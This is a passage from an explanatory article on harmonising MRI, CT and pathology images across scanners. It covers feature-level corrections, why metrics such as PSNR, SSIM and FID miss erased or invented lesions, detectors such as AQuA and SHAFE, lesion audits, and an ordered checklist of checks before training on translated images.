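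Rahbar had also tried INLP and ComBat for predicting sex and autism at new sites, without a significant gain, and suggested that the features contained too little clinical information. That cannot explain Luu and Tuchinov's result, because their features contained plenty of information about the sequence. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) also reports that, for functional MRI, which records brain activity, harmonising the features reduced differences between datasets but did not necessarily strengthen the clinical signal.

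### A partial exception for sex

Luu and Tuchinov repeated part of the study with sex as the label, using 2,186 scans from ten datasets. On new datasets, the probes scored between 0.51 and 0.69, where guessing would score 0.50. For the 26 image statistics, subtracting each dataset's mean raised accuracy from 0.51 to 0.61, and CORAL raised it to 0.65, both significant gains.

In this case, part of the problem was a shift of the whole dataset, which alignment can correct. The shift may have come from raw brightness, which is included in the image statistics and whose scale varies between MRI datasets. CORAL did not significantly help any of the seven networks, and its best result with the image statistics only matched what several of the networks achieved without correction. LEACE did not help at all. Luu and Tuchinov suggest first subtracting the means on labelled datasets to find out whether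 alignment is worth trying.

### Frozen features and invariance learned in training

Luu and Tuchinov's adversarial method changed only the finished features, so these experiments do not refute the unlearning method of Dinsdale and colleagues, which changes the feature extractor while it learns the task. Such training could in principle align the directions of different datasets, which deleting information afterwards cannot do.

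The main label was the MRI sequence, not a disease. The sequence affects the whole image, whereas a small lesion affects only a few voxels, so methods that fail on sequence labels might not fail in the same way on lesions. The public datasets also differ in their patients and in how researchers processed the scans, so the results do not isolate the effect of the scanner.

### What may work instead

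Pretraining on a wide range of scans may help. 3DINO and SAM-Med3D beat the untrained network on all ten datasets, while the two networks trained only on brain MRI did not significantly outperform it. However, 3DINO had no clear advantage in recognising sex. MedicalNet was also trained on both MRI and CT but did poorly, so variety alone may not be enough.

MedicalNet's accuracy on new datasets rose from 0.44 to 0.60 when the researchers rescaled image brightness the way 3DINO does. This was a larger gain than any removal method achieved.

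*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts* (2026) reports that the pathology models trained on the most diverse data seemed less affected by a change of scanner. But they were not among the most accurate at the diagnostic tasks, and no model was reliably robust to scanner changes.

Another option is to train the network with information about how each scan was made. Avci and colleagues trained DIST-CLIP this way, by matching scans to written descriptions of their settings. For people scanned with several sequences, tissue volumes measured from DIST-CLIP's anatomy maps varied by 16% between sequences, compared with 28% for the original scans. This approach is limited because settings are often missing or incorrect in hospital archives.

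Paired scans of the same people show how features in one dataset correspond to features in another, which dataset labels cannot show. In the two-feature example, scanning one person for both datasets would show that a T1 scan at (1, 3) in A corresponds to one at (9, 1) in B. With enough pairs, a method could learn to rotate the features as well as shift them. The University of Chicago's *Embedding-Space Harmonization for Robust Foundation Model Deployment* describes FEATMAP, which corrects features without retraining the network. According to Luu and Tuchinov, FEATMAP has succeeded with paired scans, but public datasets usually contain different people. For those datasets, they recommend adapting the network with some labelled scans from the new source.

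## Tests for invented and erased features

Researchers often judge a translated image by a score averaged over the whole picture, which a small lesion hardly affects. One such score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is

$$\text{PSNR} = -10\log_{10}(\text{MSE})$$

where MSE is the average squared difference from the correct image. The unit is the decibel (dB), and higher is better.

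Suppose a 256 by 256 pixel slice is perfect except that the generator has erased a 10 by 10 pixel lesion, which was 0.3 brighter than the surrounding tissue. The squared error is 0.09 in 100 of the 65,536 pixels, so the PSNR is about 38.6 dB, which looks excellent. Brightening every pixel by 3/256, which nobody would notice, gives the same PSNR.

Real translations also contain other errors. If these alone lower the PSNR to 30 dB, erasing the lesion lowers it by only about 0.6 dB more. Within the lesion's 100 pixels, however, the PSNR is at most 10.5 dB, so measuring it there makes the error obvious.

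### Similarity scores and how researchers prepare the scans

SSIM, the structural similarity score, is an average over small windows of the image. If each window is 11 by 11 pixels, only about 400 of the roughly 65,000 windows overlap the lesion. If the score in all 400 fell from 1 to 0, the average would drop by only 0.006. *M3-Score* (2026) states that SSIM underestimates blurring, and that SSIM and PSNR miss local structural errors in clinical images.

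Both scores require a correct target image. Haberl and colleagues instead compared translated PET scans with their sources, but this comparison penalises the change in appearance that translation is meant to produce.

SSIM also depends on how researchers prepare the scans. In the Lille doctoral thesis *Harmonisation multicentrique d’images IRM du cerveau avec des modèles génératifs non-supervisés*, Roca (2023) used brain scans of healthy young men who had each been scanned on 11 machines. Without any harmonisation, removing the skull from the images raised the average SSIM between scans of the same man from 0.684 to 0.837. Halving every brightness value instead raised it to 0.704, because the SSIM formula contains constants that depend on an assumed brightness range.

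By comparison, the three-dimensional CycleGAN that Roca and colleagues tested on other travelling subjects changed SSIM from 0.952 to 0.953 in one direction and to 0.950 in the other. Scores from papers that prepared their scans differently therefore cannot be used to rank harmonisation methods. Roca and colleagues give the example of the ImUnity team, who removed the skull from their scans and then compared their SSIM with published figures for scans that still had it.

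A higher SSIM also doesn't guarantee better measurements. When Roca adjusted the SSIM formula to each pair's brightness range and rescaled every scan to the same minimum and maximum, the score rose from 0.363 to 0.559, but the measured volumes of grey matter, white matter and fluid agreed no better than before.

### Comparing whole collections

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) does not need matching images. A network, usually one trained on everyday photographs, turns every image in two collections into features. FID compares the features' averages, μ, and their tables of variances and covariances, Σ, between real images (*r*) and generated ones (*g*):

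$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr)$$

A lower Fréchet inception distance (FID) is better, but the score describes a whole collection of images, so it cannot identify the faulty ones. It could stay the same if a generator moved a tumour from one patient's scan to another's. Erasing tumours can also improve FID, as it can the adversarial loss, when the source patients have more tumours than the target patients. *Assessing the Distributional Fidelity of Synthetic Chest X-rays* (2025) points out that FID assumes normally distributed features and is often insensitive to extreme cases, which may include rare diseases.

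Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, tested FID and many similar scores on deliberately altered brain MRI. When they blurred the edges of tumours, almost none of the scores changed noticeably, but the estimated Dice score of a network that outlines tumours fell from 0.948 to 0.845. When they removed the rarest variant of a brain artery from a collection of angiograms, FID and related scores appeared to improve.

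Scores can still miss faults when a medical network produces the features. Seyfarth, Frisch and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of reconstruction fidelity and evaluation in medical image synthesis*, planted faults in lung CT scans and chest X-rays in 233 settings. They counted a fault as detected only if the score changed by more than it normally varies between sets of real images. No score detected every fault, and the results depended on which network supplied the features.

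FID is not enough even when measured only around the lesion. *Diffusion-Based Tumor Inpainting for Renal Segmentation under Clinical Data Scarcity* (2026) measured it this way for artificial kidney tumours, because unchanged anatomy would have dominated a whole-scan score. FID still ranked the methods differently from a test of how well they helped to train a segmentation network.

### AQuA and repeated translation

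AQuA, the classifier Huang and colleagues trained on repeated round trips, checks virtually stained images for faults without using a correct version for comparison. In virtual staining, a network turns an image of unstained tissue into an imitation of an H&E slide. The unstained image records autofluorescence, the faint light that tissue itself gives off under illumination.

AQuA uses a second network to turn the imitation slide back into an autofluorescence image, which the first network then stains again. After five cycles, small errors have built up and are easier to detect. AQuA then runs several classifiers on the whole series and combines their outputs by vote. It was significantly less accurate without the repeated cycles.

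The researchers labelled every image from a fully trained staining network as acceptable and every image from a network whose training they had stopped early as unacceptable, without labelling individual hallucinations. AQuA was 99.8% accurate on kidney images and 97.8% accurate on about 2,400 lung images. PSNR could not separate the two groups, even though it used the real stained slides for comparison. AQuA also rejected every image from a network that had overfitted to a small training set, although this network failed differently, by leaving out many nuclei.

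Three pathologists rated some of the same images without seeing the real stained slides. The comparison covered 127 kidney images, 61 from poor networks, and 99 lung images, 40 from poor networks. AQuA's classifications matched the labels for all 226 images. The pathologists approved some images from the poor networks, including kidney images with missing nuclei.

The comparison with pathologists favoured AQuA, whose performance Huang and colleagues call superhuman. AQuA had been trained to recognise the output of poor networks, while the pathologists judged whether the staining looked good. The pathologists rejected one lung image that consisted almost entirely of red blood cells, but AQuA accepted it. The accuracy figures include this as a success for AQuA because the image came from a good network, although the researchers describe it as AQuA's mistake and blame a shortage of such images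 in the training data.

Averaging AQuA's scores over two images per network was enough to separate five good staining networks from five poor ones. The labels mark whole networks as good or bad, not single errors, so the evidence supports using AQuA to detect when a staining network has started to fail, perhaps after a laboratory changes how it prepares tissue.

The study did not test AQuA on scanner harmonisation. With a CycleGAN, a hidden signal might keep the repeated translations stable even after the generator has erased a lesion.

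### HalluGen and planted hallucinations

To check whether a test detects hallucinations, researchers need images with hallucinations in known locations. Experts cannot easily identify these locations. When two experts marked hallucinations in 50 images for *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025), their agreement was poor (Cohen's kappa of 0.30), so the researchers planted hallucinations themselves.

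HalluGen is about image restoration, which turns a poor scan into a better one, rather than harmonisation. The researchers degraded 1,450 high-quality brain MRI slices to imitate scans from a scanner with a weak magnet, then restored them with a diffusion model. They made three versions of each slice, one without planted errors and two that each contain a different kind of hallucination. Each hallucinated version has one to three altered patches, 16 to 24 pixels wide.

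If *A* is the process that degrades a scan, *x* the true image and *x̂* the restored one, the two kinds are

$$\text{intrinsic: } A(\hat{x}) \neq A(x) \qquad\qquad \text{extrinsic: } A(\hat{x}) = A(x),\ \hat{x} \neq x$$

An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the poor scan, for example by enlarging a ventricle that the scan shows at its normal size. An extrinsic one fits the poor scan but is wrong, such as an invented fold too fine for that scan to show. At every step, the diffusion model pulls the image towards agreement with the poor scan. The researchers planted intrinsic hallucinations by reversing this pull inside a chosen patch. They planted extrinsic ones by keeping the pull but also pushing the patch away from the true image. Two experts who tried to identify the images with planted hallucinations were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

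The table gives the AUC for separating hallucinated images from ordinary restorations. The last column covers 300 images from other restoration networks, with naturally occurring errors labelled by hand. LPIPS compares images using a neural network's features. The team tested its own measure, SHAFE, with several feature networks.

| Measure | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
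| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE, ResNet50 features | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE, MedSAM features | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE, DINOv3 features | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Multi-scale SSIM, which compares images at several resolutions, did well on intrinsic hallucinations. It did worse than chance on extrinsic ones, usually giving the hallucinated image the better score. Only SHAFE did well on both kinds.

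SHAFE measures the difference δ between the features of each patch and those of the true image, then gives the worst patches the most weight:

$$\text{SHAFE} = \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\delta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\delta_j/\tau}}$$

If 255 patches differ by 0.02 and one differs by 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.022, almost the same as the 0.02 it would be if every patch differed by 0.02. With τ set to 0.05, SHAFE is 0.49.

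SHAFE with ResNet50 features was no better than PSNR on natural errors, so the choice of feature network matters here too. The hand labels may also be unreliable, because the two experts agreed poorly with each other.

SHAFE needs the true image, which most harmonisation projects lack. Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that receives only the restored image and the low-quality scan. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for natural errors. A harmonisation team could train a similar detector on pairs of source and translated scans, but would first need realistic examples of harmonisation errors.

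The check for contradictions with the input is also harder to apply, because there is usually no known formula for turning one scanner's image into another's. Conversion between CT kernels may be an exception. If a generator has turned a soft-kernel image into a hard-kernel one, a filter based on the two kernels could soften it again, and any large difference from the original would be suspicious.

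### Travelling subjects and scanner classifiers

Travelling subjects are people scanned on every machine in a study. They are useful for testing whether a classifier can still identify the scanner after harmonisation, because it cannot rely on differences between the people scanned on each machine. Most travelling subjects are healthy, so their scans reveal little about how harmonisation affects lesions.

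Chen, Torbati and colleagues (2024), in *Superpixel-ComBat modeling*, did this with 18 people and four scanners, training the classifiers on nine people and testing them on the other nine. The classifiers were right 82% of the time on the original scans, 58% after CALAMITI (an earlier method from HACA3's developers), 50% after MISPEL (another neural network) and 45% after the team's own method, which applies ComBat to small clusters of voxels. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so all three methods left traces of the scanner. CALAMITI also raised SSIM for four of the six pairs of scanners without significantly reducing the variation in grey matter volume.

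Chen and colleagues trained a new classifier for each method. This matters because a change in the clues alone may make an old classifier fail, as Islam and colleagues found.

When the scans come from different patients, a classifier may identify the site from differences in how many patients are ill, so its success does not prove that harmonisation failed. Hu and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake. A method that wrongly removes the effects of age, for instance, appears to work well because it makes the sites harder to identify.

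Low accuracy also reveals nothing about individual patients, since a generator that made every brain look alike would reduce the classifier to guessing.

### Measuring lesions before and after

A lesion audit tests directly for erased disease. Experts outline lesions on the source scans, and the team measures each lesion's size, edges and contrast with surrounding tissue before and after translation. Contrast is more useful than brightness because translation changes brightness on purpose. Small and faint lesions need separate results, since an average over all lesion volume would mostly reflect the large ones.

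The number of lesions limits what the audit can prove. If none of *n* independent lesions disappears, the 95% upper limit for the true rate of erasure is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test on 30 lesions finds none erased, the generator could still be erasing almost one in ten. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 lesions, again with none erased. Teams with few real cases can add simulated lesions to source scans before translation, as St-Jean and colleagues did with swelling, but a generator may treat real disease differently.

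Lesion outlines from the source scans cannot be used to find lesions that the generator has invented elsewhere. A team can look for these by translating scans of people known to be free of the disease and having someone search the results for signs of it.

### Blinded readers

Medical researchers often ask doctors to tell real images from artificial ones. This tests whether an image is realistic, but a realistic image can still be wrong. In AQuA, pathologists approved tissue images that were missing nuclei.

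A more informative test is to have a reader rate the original and the translated image separately, without knowing which is which, and then compare the ratings. A neuroradiologist working with Roca and colleagues did this, and the ratings agreed closely even for enlarged perivascular spaces, which are small pockets of fluid around blood vessels. This agreement is better evidence that fine detail survived than a high SSIM would be.

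A reader who rates the images separately can miss a change they were not asked to rate. After the blinded round, the reader can view the original and harmonised images side by side and look for anything that has appeared or vanished. It is better to use two readers, because one reader's judgement of a subtle change may not be reproducible.

### A comparison with untranslated data

The most relevant test for training data is to train the same diagnostic model on translated and on untranslated images, then compare the results. *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025) calls this kind of test the gold standard, after finding that FID was inconsistent with classification and segmentation results for retinal images.

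The test images should be real scans from the target machine with labels drawn directly on them, because translated images could contain the same generator errors as the training set. A third model, trained on histogram-matched images, would make the comparison fairer.

Accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the training data can be misleading. Hu and colleagues point out that if diagnosis is correlated with hospital, perfect harmonisation stops the model from using the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis, so its accuracy on those hospitals' patients should fall. Only a test at other hospitals could show whether the model had improved.

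The comparison also covers only one task. When Deo and colleagues slightly reversed the normal contrast between grey and white matter, FID and similar scores changed, but the estimated Dice score for outlining blood vessels stayed at 0.91. A team reusing translated images for a second task has to repeat the test for that task.

### An order of checks before training

A team about to train on translated images could start with the cheapest checks and leave the full training comparison until last.

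1. Compare the source and target patients by age, diagnosis and severity before training the generator. A large difference gives the generator a reason to add or erase disease.
2. Set aside some patients from both scanners and keep them out of the generator's training. Otherwise a generator that has memorised its training patients may look accurate.
3. Look through the translated images and compare reference values, such as liver uptake in PET or average tissue density in CT. This catches broken images, swapped tissues and shifted measurements.
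4. If travelling subjects or paired CT reconstructions are available, compare organ volumes and other measurements with those from the real target images. Disagreement can expose moved boundaries and plausible but incorrect values.
5. Audit outlined lesions, with separate results for small ones, and search translated scans of healthy people for new lesions. If lesions vanish, shrink or appear, the original labels no longer fit and the team should stop here.
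6. Have blinded readers compare a sample of originals and translations. They may find changes to a second disease that nobody had outlined.
7. Train a new scanner classifier on translated images from comparable groups of patients. High accuracy means that a diagnostic model could still use the scanner as a shortcut.
8. Train the diagnostic model on original, histogram-matched and translated images, and test all three versions on real target scans. Poor results for the translated version can reveal mismatched labels, lost detail or reliance on a signal that real scans lack. Separate results for each disease and lesion size keep a gain on common cases from hiding a loss on rare ones.
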